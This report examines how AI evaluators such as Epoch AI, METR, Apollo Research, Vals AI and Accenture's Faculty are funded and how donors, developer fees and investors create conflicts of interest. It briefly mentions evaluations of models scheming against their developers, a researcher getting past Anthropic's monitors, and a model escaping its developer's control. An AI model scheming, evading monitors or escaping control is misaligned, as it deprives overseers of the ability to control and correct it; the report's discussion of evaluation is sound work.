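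Even without its $22.7 million grant in October 2026, Coefficient's share would still be 92 per cent. Stated gifts from all other donors since 2022 total $2.2 million, enough to run Epoch for a little over five months at its 2025 rate of spending.

Coefficient's grants in order of date show what it has been like to depend on this donor.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | General support | $1,960,000 |
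| February 2023 | Worldview investigations | $188,558 |
| April 2023 | General support | $6,922,565 |
| April 2024 | General support | $4,132,488 |
| March 2025 | Improvements to FrontierMath | $70,000 |
| April 2025 | General support | $8,500,000 |
| March 2026 | Public data centre tracker | $2,740,000 |
| July 2026 | Computing | $600,000 |
| October 2026 | General support | $22,732,096 |

Coefficient has given 92 per cent of this money as general support, which Epoch can spend as it chooses. The general support grants came 10, 12, 12 and 18 months apart. The two-year grant that Epoch lists under April 2024 (Longterm Wiki dates it February 2025) had not ended when the next one came. The April 2025 grant would have covered about 20 months of spending at the 2025 rate, and Coefficient renewed it after 18 months.

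Epoch did not have the security of standing funding at the time, although its grants look much like standing funding in hindsight. The general grant of 2024 was 40 per cent smaller than the one before it, and the next was twice as large. The grants may cover periods of different lengths, so Epoch's yearly income probably varied less than the grants did. Even so, an organisation that must build test suites years ahead could not have predicted these changes. Epoch also kept receiving grants, and a study of evaluators whose main donor withdrew might look very different.

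### METR's three funding figures

METR has grown from a small spin-off into a well-funded organisation. There are three public figures for its funding: an award of about $17 million, contributions of $13.6 million and commitments of about $71 million. These can't be added together because each measures something different and they may overlap.

METR describes its award from the Audacious Project as its first funding on an institutional scale. The Audacious Project, based at the conference organiser TED, brings together large donors to back a few ambitious projects each year. Its members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. In October 2024 it arranged about $38 million for Project Canary, the joint programme of METR and RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* gives METR's share as about $17 million, which leaves about $21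 million for RAND.

The award is hard to classify because it came from a pool of donors and paid for a project almost as broad as METR's mission. METR was to develop ways of assessing how well AI systems act as autonomous agents, and to help companies and governments run the tests. RAND expected the project's shared tools to make it much easier for new evaluators to start. Donors who pay for shared tools therefore support the whole field, including organisations they don't know about.

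METR's tax return for 2024, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, records $13,603,035 in contributions, or 99.7 per cent of its revenue. The remainder was investment income. METR reported no revenue from services, which supports its claim that it does not sell evaluations to AI companies, although this part of the return does not identify the donors. METR spent $8,234,524 and ended the year with net assets of $5,404,631. (Impala gives the same spending figure for 2025, but it evidently comes from this return.)

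METR's 2024 contributions of $13.6 million are smaller than its share of the Audacious award, so the 2024 accounts can't include that whole share. Some of the $13.6 million may also not have been new money. Impala lists the Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent, among METR's 2024 donors, and puts the largest grant it found at over $4.5 million. If the Center made that grant, a third of the year's contributions may have been a transfer of funds that the same team had raised earlier. METR's net surplus for 2024 equals its net assets at the end of the year, which is also consistent with these being its first accounts.

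At the end of 2024, METR's net assets would have covered just under eight months of spending at that year's rate, slightly less than Apollo's runway at the time. Two of the best-known evaluators in the world therefore had less than a year of money in hand, although METR was presumably due further payments from the Audacious Project.

In 2024, METR's costs were about to rise. Pay made up half of its spending that year, and no employee listed on its tax return received more than about $275,000 from METR and related organisations combined. The top salary in its 2026 job advertisements was nearly twice that. A donor who based a multi-year grant on METR's 2024 salaries would have paid for far fewer senior researchers than planned.

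In November 2025 METR was still seeking funding for each of its main lines of work. By 14 August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. It intends to use the money to study what AI agents can do unaided, track recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems), test developers' monitoring, assess risks and investigate incidents.

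Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million METR raised in six months to get annual commitments of $142 million. This is misleading, because an organisation that has just raised several years' money may raise very little in the next six months. The $71 million is better understood as a reserve that METR will draw down.

### METR's rules for donors

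METR has always refused money from AI companies, and it has become stricter about gifts from their employees. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, METR said it would accept donations from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

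The old limit was generous enough that, applied to the contributions METR received in 2024, it would have let employees of the companies being tested give almost $6.8 million. That would have looked bad even if none of them wanted a favourable report. METR would also have had to track the total and decide who counted as senior. A complete ban is easier to check and explain.

Without the words "at the direction of", an employee could get around the ban by giving through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose manager makes grants at the donor's suggestion. Rich people often give indirectly, and three of the individual gifts on Epoch's list came through such funds.

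METR is giving up potential income at a time when Anthropic's stock market listing has made many of its employees wealthy. The people who know most about AI risk, and may care most about reducing it, can no longer fund METR's work on it. The loss seems worth accepting for an organisation whose influence depends on trust. Having raised $71 million, METR can also afford to forgo this income more easily than a new evaluator could.

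METR does not mention former employees or investors in its published wording. Apparently, someone could leave Anthropic with a large block of shares and donate the next day, and a foundation that owns part of the company could also donate. These omissions became important in September 2026.

### Dependence on donors

Evaluators often present donations as the independent alternative to developers' fees. A foundation isn't trying to sell a model, so it has less reason than a developer to want a particular score. But an evaluator can depend on a donor as heavily as on a customer. Epoch AI, for example, would have to shrink drastically if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

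A donor in this position mainly influences which questions evaluators ask, and rarely needs to interfere with their results. Open Philanthropy placed its grants to both Apollo and Epoch under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so both organisations know what sort of work is likely to attract its support. Someone who thinks AI's effects on jobs or discrimination deserve more attention could fairly complain that a few donors have set the agenda, even if every published figure is correct. Epoch tries to protect its figures by asking, before it takes on a partner, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

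METR's donors appear more varied than Epoch's. It names more than a dozen, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street and Dylan Field, co-founder of the software company Figma. Several are large, long-established foundations with no special connection to AI safety. But METR's page gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether one donor provides 5 per cent of the money or 60 per cent. Epoch looks less independent mainly because it has disclosed more about its funding.

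### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer host embedded evaluators long-term. He named METR as an example. Critics immediately asked whether METR was independent enough for the job.

Bass (2026), a Substack author, made the most widely read accusation in a post on X on 14 September. He argued that METR depends on Anthropic's success because the foundation behind much AI safety funding owns a large block of Anthropic shares, so METR's donors have more to give when the shares rise. He also claimed that the same money pays for journalism about AI danger, which increases demand for evaluators. He concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. Protos reported nearly 5 million views for the post but had not checked whether its claims were true.

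The argument has several links, and the evidence for them varies.

| Link | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation owns Anthropic shares | Moskovitz confirmed that the shares are in "our foundation" | Anthropic does not appear by name in Good Ventures' latest available tax filing |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | Forbes put the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion | 0.8% is an upper limit |
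| The foundation's money reaches METR | Open Philanthropy apparently recommended about $1.5 million to METR's former parent in 2022 | METR's list of named donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving |
| METR's findings favour Anthropic as a result | Bass infers it from the incentive | He gives no example of a finding that METR changed |

The third link is crucial and the hardest to settle from public records. METR's list ends with "many others", and money could also reach METR through pooled funds whose contributors it does not name. Protos documents $3.7 million in grants from Coefficient to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism but cites no current grant to METR. Bass's description of the foundation as the "overwhelming funder" of a whole network is therefore much better supported for some organisations than for METR.

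Moskovitz replied that he gets "no personal benefit" from the shares. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Neither reply answers the whole accusation, because a foundation can give away more when its investments grow, whether or not its founder profits, and Coefficient can influence how the foundation spends money without owning its shares.

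Bass greatly overstates how much METR needs Anthropic to succeed. If the foundation did own $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares and the price fell by 90 per cent, the remaining $770 million would still be more than ten times what METR raised in its record six months. A donor that cared about evaluation could keep funding it. A collapse might well make the donor cut its giving, but the recipients would have no obvious way to prevent this by evaluating Anthropic's models too favourably.

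His theory is also very hard to test because it fits every possible finding. He can say that a reassuring METR report about Anthropic protects the shares, and that a frightening one feeds the fear that brings in donations. This gives readers no way to recognise a biased finding. METR's record includes results that embarrassed Anthropic, such as the embedded researcher who got past the company's monitors. A few critical reports can't prove that METR is unbiased, but they count against the idea that it works for the company.

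METR's defence is its written policy. According to Protos, METR states there that it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company, and that it seeks "broad and independent funders". METR also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. These rules directly address the charge that METR is on AI companies' payroll, but not the charge that a donor may hold shares in a company METR assesses, because its published ban on donations applies to the companies' employees.

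David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, also questioned METR's independence, citing its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Infobae, which reported his criticism, noted that several of METR's main funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded research on AI risk. The outlet found no proof that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions or that the two have a joint plan to shape regulation in their favour.

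### Social ties

Personal connections are better documented than the financial ones. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges praises METR for its candour but argues that its staff could not meet the standard for accountants, who would normally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people under audit.

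METR's page *Holden Karnofsky* once listed Karnofsky as an unpaid adviser while he was director of AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, a funder he had co-founded. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI developer Anthropic and sister of its chief executive. METR disclosed the marriage on the same page. The disclosure let readers judge the conflict, but an ordinary audit firm would probably have looked for a different adviser.

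These ties could affect METR's judgment even if every donor were neutral. Researchers may find it harder to accuse friends of negligence than to lose a grant, and they and those friends may share assumptions that neither side notices. Replacing all of METR's donors with a government contract wouldn't remove the problem, because the same people would still know each other.

One practical reason for these connections is that people who can judge a developer's safety arguments have often worked at a developer. If METR applied the accountants' standard to the whole organisation, it might lose much of the knowledge that makes its work useful. It would lose less under a narrower rule that barred individual researchers from assessing companies where a partner or close friend works, or in which they own shares. But this rule would be harder to apply at METR's present size, when one assessment can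 occupy a tenth of the staff.

Funders' links to developers also extend beyond effective altruism and Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences, which supports both METR and Epoch, was co-founded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Critics in September said much less about that connection, although METR assesses Google too. If shareholdings and past employment disqualify a donor, the same rule should apply to every developer. A strict rule would exclude many of the people with the money and interest to fund evaluation.

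The worry about Moskovitz's money applies more clearly to Epoch than to METR, since nearly all the donations on Epoch's own list come through Coefficient Giving. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains from these shares would give it more money when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, since an AI boom would also raise salaries and computing costs, but it could give Epoch a direct, if small, financial interest in the companies whose models it ranks.

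## Fees from AI developers and capital from investors

AI developers have the most use for an evaluation before a release and are best able to pay for it. Fees can grow as developers release more models, and an evaluator that earns enough from them no longer has to wait for a foundation to renew its grant. Investors provide money that lets an evaluator hire people and build products before customers pay, and they expect a share of later profits. In both cases, the evaluator's income comes to depend on how AI companies respond to its findings.

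### The developer-pays contract

When an AI developer pays for an evaluation, the contract determines who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator examines, who owns the results and who decides whether to hire it again. These terms affect the evaluator's independence more than the size of the fee does.

The developer normally chooses its outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, describes outside assessors as experts whom the company invites. A company that can choose among several evaluators can pick one whose methods suit it.

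The developer also has a strong say over the scope of an evaluation. It can ask whether a model's safeguards resist a list of known attacks and leave out whether its own staff follow the safety procedures. The resulting report may be accurate, and the public may still learn nothing about the most serious risk. Some contracts aren't mainly for the public. Goodfire, one of four evaluators that OpenAI brought inside the company in November 2026, will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish its findings, but this work is closer to consulting than to an outside check.

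A developer that owns the findings of an evaluation can publicise the favourable ones and withhold the rest, so readers who see only favourable reports can't know whether there were unfavourable ones. If the developer also owns the test, its access to the questions and answers gives it an advantage over competitors who take the same test.

Finally, the developer decides whether to renew the contract. Over five years, it makes this decision once under a five-year contract and ten times under six-month contracts. Short contracts are sensible for a new service, since neither side knows yet what it needs, but they mean the evaluator is always close to its next negotiation.

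An evaluator can negotiate all of this. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, for example, bars OpenAI from requesting redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But an evaluator with 30 employees and one very large client has little bargaining power.

### How the hope of repeat business affects findings

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" This worry can be rational even if no developer has made a threat.

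Suppose each contract brings in a fee of F, and the developer renews with probability r after a favourable report. A client who renews will then buy 1/(1 − r) more contracts on average, counting the renewed one. If one unfavourable report lowers the chance of the next renewal from r to s, the evaluator's expected loss is

(r − s) × F / (1 − r)

If the fee is $1 million and the chance of renewal is 90 per cent after a favourable report and 60 per cent after an unfavourable one, a candid but unfavourable report would reduce the evaluator's expected future fees by 0.3 × $1 million / 0.1 = $3 million. That is three times the fee for writing the report, even though the developer would still be more likely than not to hire the evaluator again. The loss in profit would be smaller, since the evaluator would also avoid the cost of doing the lost work.

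Concern for its reputation gives the evaluator a reason not to be lenient. Suppose it has five such clients and would lose all of them if someone exposed a lenient report. Its expected future fees are 5 × 0.9 × $10 million = $45 million, so leniency pays only if the chance of exposure is below 3/45, or about 7 per cent. With a single client, the future fees are $9 million and leniency pays up to a 33 per cent chance of exposure. An evaluator with many clients therefore has a stronger financial incentive to be honest, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. It is also doubtful that clients would leave after an exposure, because a developer that wanted a lenient report has little reason to object to one until regulators or customers stop accepting it.

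Findings can become biased even if every evaluator is honest and none changes its views, because developers can renew lenient evaluators more often than strict ones. For example, if developers start with five lenient and five strict evaluators, and each round renew 90 per cent of the lenient ones and 60 per cent of the strict ones, about 3.6 lenient and 1.1 strict evaluators will remain in business after three rounds. The lenient share will have risen from 50 to 77 per cent.

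Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers' favour. Fathom promotes government-licensed evaluators, so he is also arguing for his own proposal, but the arithmetic above supports him.

Individuals face the same incentive through their careers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from a company while assessing it, and describes a similar real case. METR disclosed that one evaluator on its autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist for AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, asks whether staff simultaneously work for the company. METR answered "No", which was accurate but did not reveal the conflict. Bak-Coleman points out that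 scientific journals commonly ask about earlier ties too, and that *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. METR took no fee for this work, so refusing developers' money evidently does not rule out the prospect of a future reward.

### Charging market rates or refusing payment

Apollo Research charges for its evaluations. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says that evaluation should be modelled on larger, established industries and that evaluators should receive fair pay. Until better mechanisms exist, Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value.

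An evaluator that charges a market rate rather than a token fee avoids subsidising the developer. If it charges far more than the market rate, the excess is in effect a gift from the developer. Epoch AI similarly sets its consulting prices to avoid accidentally subsidising its partners. A fair rate is hard to determine, however, because so few organisations buy or sell the service.

Apollo charges fees and has four rules on conflicts of interest. Each rule blocks a form of influence, but the table lists what a developer could still do without breaking it.

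| Apollo's rule | Influence it blocks | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Accept no pay that depends on the outcome | A bonus for a good result | The developer hires someone else next time |
| Accept no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | A reward in the form of a gift or share purchase | The developer offers more evaluation work |
| Recuse anyone with a financial interest in the company from that evaluation | Staff who gain when the company's shares rise | Friends and former colleagues of its staff take part |
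| Accept no work that would misrepresent the research or its results | A distorted account of the findings | The developer publicises an accurate but narrow result |

The ban on outcome-based pay is the most important of the four and the easiest to satisfy on paper. A contract can guarantee Apollo the full fee whatever it finds, but Apollo's chance of another contract still depends on its findings. Only a commitment that outlasts the current report, such as a multi-year contract that the developer can't easily cancel, would solve this problem.

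METR avoids the conflict of interest that fees can create by accepting no compensation for its assessments. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists these assessments, going back to those of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR also took no money when OpenAI enlisted its staff after the attack on Hugging Face. This matters because a report on a company's own security failure is especially awkward for that company.

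METR's donors bear the cost. If a METR researcher costs $600,000 a year with all expenses, as guessed earlier, the 44 researcher-weeks METR spent at Anthropic cost about $570,000. A donor could fairly ask why charity should pay this for a company worth close to $1 trillion. If METR had to answer four questions every quarter at five developers, it would need 77 researchers, who would cost about $46 million a year and use up its $71 million of commitments in a year and a half.

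METR's policy therefore suits a few contentious assessments better than routine coverage of the whole industry. Apollo's policy is easier to expand, but readers have to take more on trust. A reassuring report from Apollo would be more convincing if Apollo went beyond its four rules and published the length of its contract with the company under assessment and the share of Apollo's income that comes from that company.

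### Anthropic's payment to Accenture

Anthropic has chosen to pay for its own embedded evaluation, at least for now. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 18 September 2026) describes an arrangement with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty's staff will try to make models and safeguards fail, and will assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

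Anthropic acknowledged in the post that there was no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It would pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but it thought the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. These positions are consistent, because no pooled fund for this purpose existed in September and waiting for one could have taken years.

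Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's minimum averages $200 million a year, nearly three times the total commitments METR raised in its best six months. The companies describe the money as investment in building capacity, so not all of it is fees, and they have only said what they expect to spend.

Accenture seems to be investing its own $1 billion because it expects a new market to develop. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, the agreement is not exclusive and Accenture will offer similar services to other developers. Having several clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but would also give it a reason to avoid alarming prospective clients.

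The fee may not be the main conflict, because Accenture already did a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Faculty was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic on AI safety when Accenture agreed to buy it, according to *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (eWeek, 2026).

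Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt its sales. This would be true even if a government paid all of Faculty's fees. Anthropic presents the relationship as an advantage because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. The point about expertise is fair, and it is common in a young field, where the people who know most about a product often sell it.

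On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter through the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of evaluators behind AEF-1. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture fails this condition on any ordinary reading. The signatories also want funding arrangements that guarantee evaluators continued income after unflattering findings. A contract with Anthropic could do this only if Anthropic gave up some of its power to end the contract.

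Anthropic plans to use several evaluators, not only Accenture, under different funding arrangements. It was also discussing with METR and other nonprofits how they might use their own money to test parts of embedded evaluation. If Faculty and a donor-funded evaluator reached different conclusions about the same safeguards, outsiders would learn something about both Anthropic and how its fees affect evaluations.

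### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over developer funding concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, which OpenAI funded. The damage came from the contract's secrecy and ownership terms, and no one has shown that OpenAI's money changed a result.

OpenAI commissioned Epoch to produce 300 problems for a benchmark. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the questions and solutions, although it had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. The contract prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding or the data access until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model.

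On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3 and claimed a score of about 25 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark, where no earlier model had passed 2 per cent. Epoch updated its paper around the same time to thank OpenAI for its support. Readers could now see from the acknowledgement that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but not that it also held most of the problems and answers.

In January 2025, a contractor who used the name Meemi wrote on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had been unaware of OpenAI's involvement. The same month, Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported on X that six mathematicians who had contributed substantially did not know OpenAI would have access that others lacked. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part had they known.

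Some critics also doubted the o3 score. Access to a test can help a company raise its model's score even if it never trains on the problems, because engineers who have seen them know which techniques come up often and can choose training data or settings accordingly. There was no evidence that OpenAI had done this, but outsiders had no way to verify a verbal promise.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch then prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

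In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and obtained a score of about 10 per cent. The released model differed from the December one, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But because OpenAI had seen so much of the benchmark, people had reason to suspect cheating in what might otherwise have been a minor technical matter.

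Epoch AI now commits to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Its public list of paid work includes OpenAI's original commission and two further OpenAI projects from 2026: an audit of FrontierMath's data and a program for checking answers to unsolved problems. It also lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic. Epoch may omit engagements under $30,000.

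The new commitment is a real improvement because it covers both facts that the old contract kept secret. But it sets no deadline, so it may still permit a delay like the one in the FrontierMath contract, which did eventually allow disclosure. An evaluator could close this gap by refusing any contract that delays disclosure beyond the day contributors start work. If Epoch had insisted on this in 2024, it would have lost some bargaining power over the fee and might have lost the whole commission, but the mathematicians could have made an informed choice.

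### Apollo Research becomes a company

Investment allows an evaluator to grow without depending entirely on developer contracts. Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was moving its work from a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation. The corporation can pay profits to shareholders, but its directors must weigh its public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests.

Apollo expected demand for its evaluations and safety research to keep growing and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also believed AI safety would become a large market and wanted to help shape it. The change addresses some of the fundraising problems Apollo described in 2024 and lets it offer its researchers shares.

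The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, its first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. Apollo says that investors wanted to buy more shares than it was selling, but it did not announce how much it raised. It is using the capital to build a separate product team, whose first tools monitor AI coding agents and help users control them. Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's research and some of its governance work.

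Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, and the first mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting rapid AI progress. Mission directors will hold one of the board's three seats, or two if it grows to six. They can object, ask for documents and resign in public, but unless they have special veto powers, the other directors can outvote them.

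The change also meant that research funded by donors would benefit private shareholders. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that price. Any remaining money must serve the nonprofit's mission, for example by supporting research on scheming or helping other evaluators. This protects donors reasonably well if the valuation was right, but research is hard to price when there is barely a market for it, and Apollo has not published the figure. Donors may also have valued Apollo's independence from investors, which the payment does not restore. Apollo says it had told foundations that such a change was possible, and had discussed the idea publicly since 2023.

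### Vals AI's $40 million

Vals AI was a business from the start. It builds benchmarks of work that lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors do, and keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. In August, its chief executive announced in *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) that Vals had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. Krishnan also reported that revenue had grown to eight times the figure for all of 2025 and that the customer base had doubled.

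Vals has an important advantage over evaluators paid only by developers, because businesses use its results to choose which models to buy, and buyers want to know if a model is bad. If such customers provide most of its revenue, Vals has a commercial reason to be accurate. But 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* says that "both sides of the market" use the company's systems, including AI developers who want to see how their models perform, and presents this as a benefit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals's results in the documents they publish with their models. Vals has not said what share of its revenue comes from developers, which would be the most useful figure for judging its independence.

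Investors also put pressure on evaluators. If the $400 million valuation includes the new money, the investors bought 10 per cent of Vals, and a tenfold return would require a company worth $4 billion. Vals is unlikely to reach that value by publishing free rankings, so it will probably have to sell more private testing, tools and advice. It will then have trouble finding staff time for a careful assessment of a rare catastrophic risk when a bank wants work done this month. Commercial evaluators don't ignore public risks altogether, though. Vals's August releases included benchmarks for cybersecurity and for AI systems that improve AI, the latter made with CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers.

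The lead investor was Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which took part in a 2024 funding round for xAI. An investor with shares in both an evaluator and a developer could gain more from a flattering score than from an accurate one. Apollo's rule against taking money from companies it evaluates would not cover such an investor, because the money comes from a third party.

AEF-1 has the same gap for competitors. Bak-Coleman notes that it requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, OpenAI might reasonably wonder whether a critical report from Goodfire served Anthropic, and readers might wonder the same about a mild report on Anthropic.

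### Selling products to the companies under evaluation

An evaluator that also sells safety products to a developer has more to lose from a critical report. If it earns $1 million from evaluating a company and $5 million a year from selling that company a monitoring tool, publishing a critical report puts both at risk. The evaluation could even become a loss leader, sold cheaply to attract customers for the monitoring tool.

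Commercial incentives can also make findings too alarming. Apollo Research tests models for scheming and sells monitoring tools, so a frightening result can help its sales. Because the bias could be in either direction, readers can't correct for it by assuming that every report is too favourable to the developer.

Evaluators that sell products also risk reviewing their own work. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo is assessing whether the company's safeguards would detect a model that worked against the company. Apollo would be reviewing its own product if those safeguards included it, though nothing suggests that they do. Goodfire is in a similar position. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to analyse OpenAI's models, thezvi reports, and a useful analysis would advertise the platform to the client best able to buy it.

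Apollo's separation of research from products helps, especially if the researchers' pay doesn't depend on sales. But both teams have the same shareholders. None of Apollo's four published rules forbids selling a product to a company that it evaluates, and Apollo plans to give priority to customers at the frontier of building or using AI agents. It could adopt a simple rule of refusing evaluation contracts from any developer that buys its monitoring tool. Apollo might lose important customers, but readers would not have to trust an internal separation they can't inspect.

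Accountants have also faced the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the companies they assess. In 2000 Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for selling it other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts and losses, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business. In 2002 Congress banned auditors of public companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

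Enron's $52 million in fees was only about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, but Enron mattered far more to the Houston office that handled the account. Similarly, Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and could easily survive losing Anthropic's fees, but the people in charge of Faculty's work at Anthropic may feel less secure about their own jobs.

Enron is a single case and doesn't prove that consulting fees usually corrupt audits. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between how much auditors earned from non-audit services and their willingness to warn that a struggling client might fail. Fear of lawsuits and reputational damage may have kept most auditors honest. AI evaluators have less reason to fear lawsuits because no established professional standard defines negligence in their work.

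### Evidence from credit ratings

*Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains a16z's investment by comparing Vals with the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P. It argues that buyers in every large market eventually need an independent scorekeeper. The comparison is apt but uncomfortable, because those agencies get their fees mainly from the companies whose bonds they rate.

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and its rating expresses how likely the borrower is to repay. For decades, rating agencies sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the borrowers who issue the bonds. A common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. The same free-riding makes public AI evaluations hard to sell.

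Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P followed for corporate bonds in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap between these dates as a natural experiment. They took bonds that both agencies had rated and compared the difference between the two ratings before and after S&P's switch:

effect = (S&P − Moody's, after 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before 1974)

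Subtracting Moody's rating from S&P's rating of the same bond removes most of the influence of the economy and the issuer's finances, which should affect both agencies' ratings. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's on average while S&P still charged investors. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because the bonds promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. This makes a conflict of interest a more likely explanation, since a general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised the other ratings too. However, the study covers one switch by one agency, and a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. Issuers who pay may also share more information, which could justify some of the increase.

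Other studies examine what happens when more rating agencies enter the market. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings by Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default as Fitch, a third large agency that also charges issuers, gained market share. Xia (2014), by contrast, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to its credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began rating the same company. These results suggest that letting AI developers choose among evaluators they pay could lower standards, and that adding even one evaluator with different funding could raise them.

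Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated gave those companies inflated ratings before they moved, compared with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The study found no such inflation for the other companies these analysts covered. This supports Bak-Coleman's complaint that a check on current employment is too narrow.

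### Where the comparison fails

Leniency is harder to detect in AI evaluation than in credit ratings, and reputation is a weaker defence against it. Over the years, defaults among thousands of rated bonds show whether a credit rating agency was too generous. AI evaluators have no comparable record. If a report concludes that a model could not escape its developer's control and no escape occurs, the evaluator may have been right, or the model may never have tried to escape.

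Credit rating agencies have thousands of clients, while evaluators of the most advanced AI models have perhaps five or six. The agencies came closest to relying on so few clients in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a small number of banks brought them large volumes of mortgage securities. Many of those securities received top ratings and later failed.

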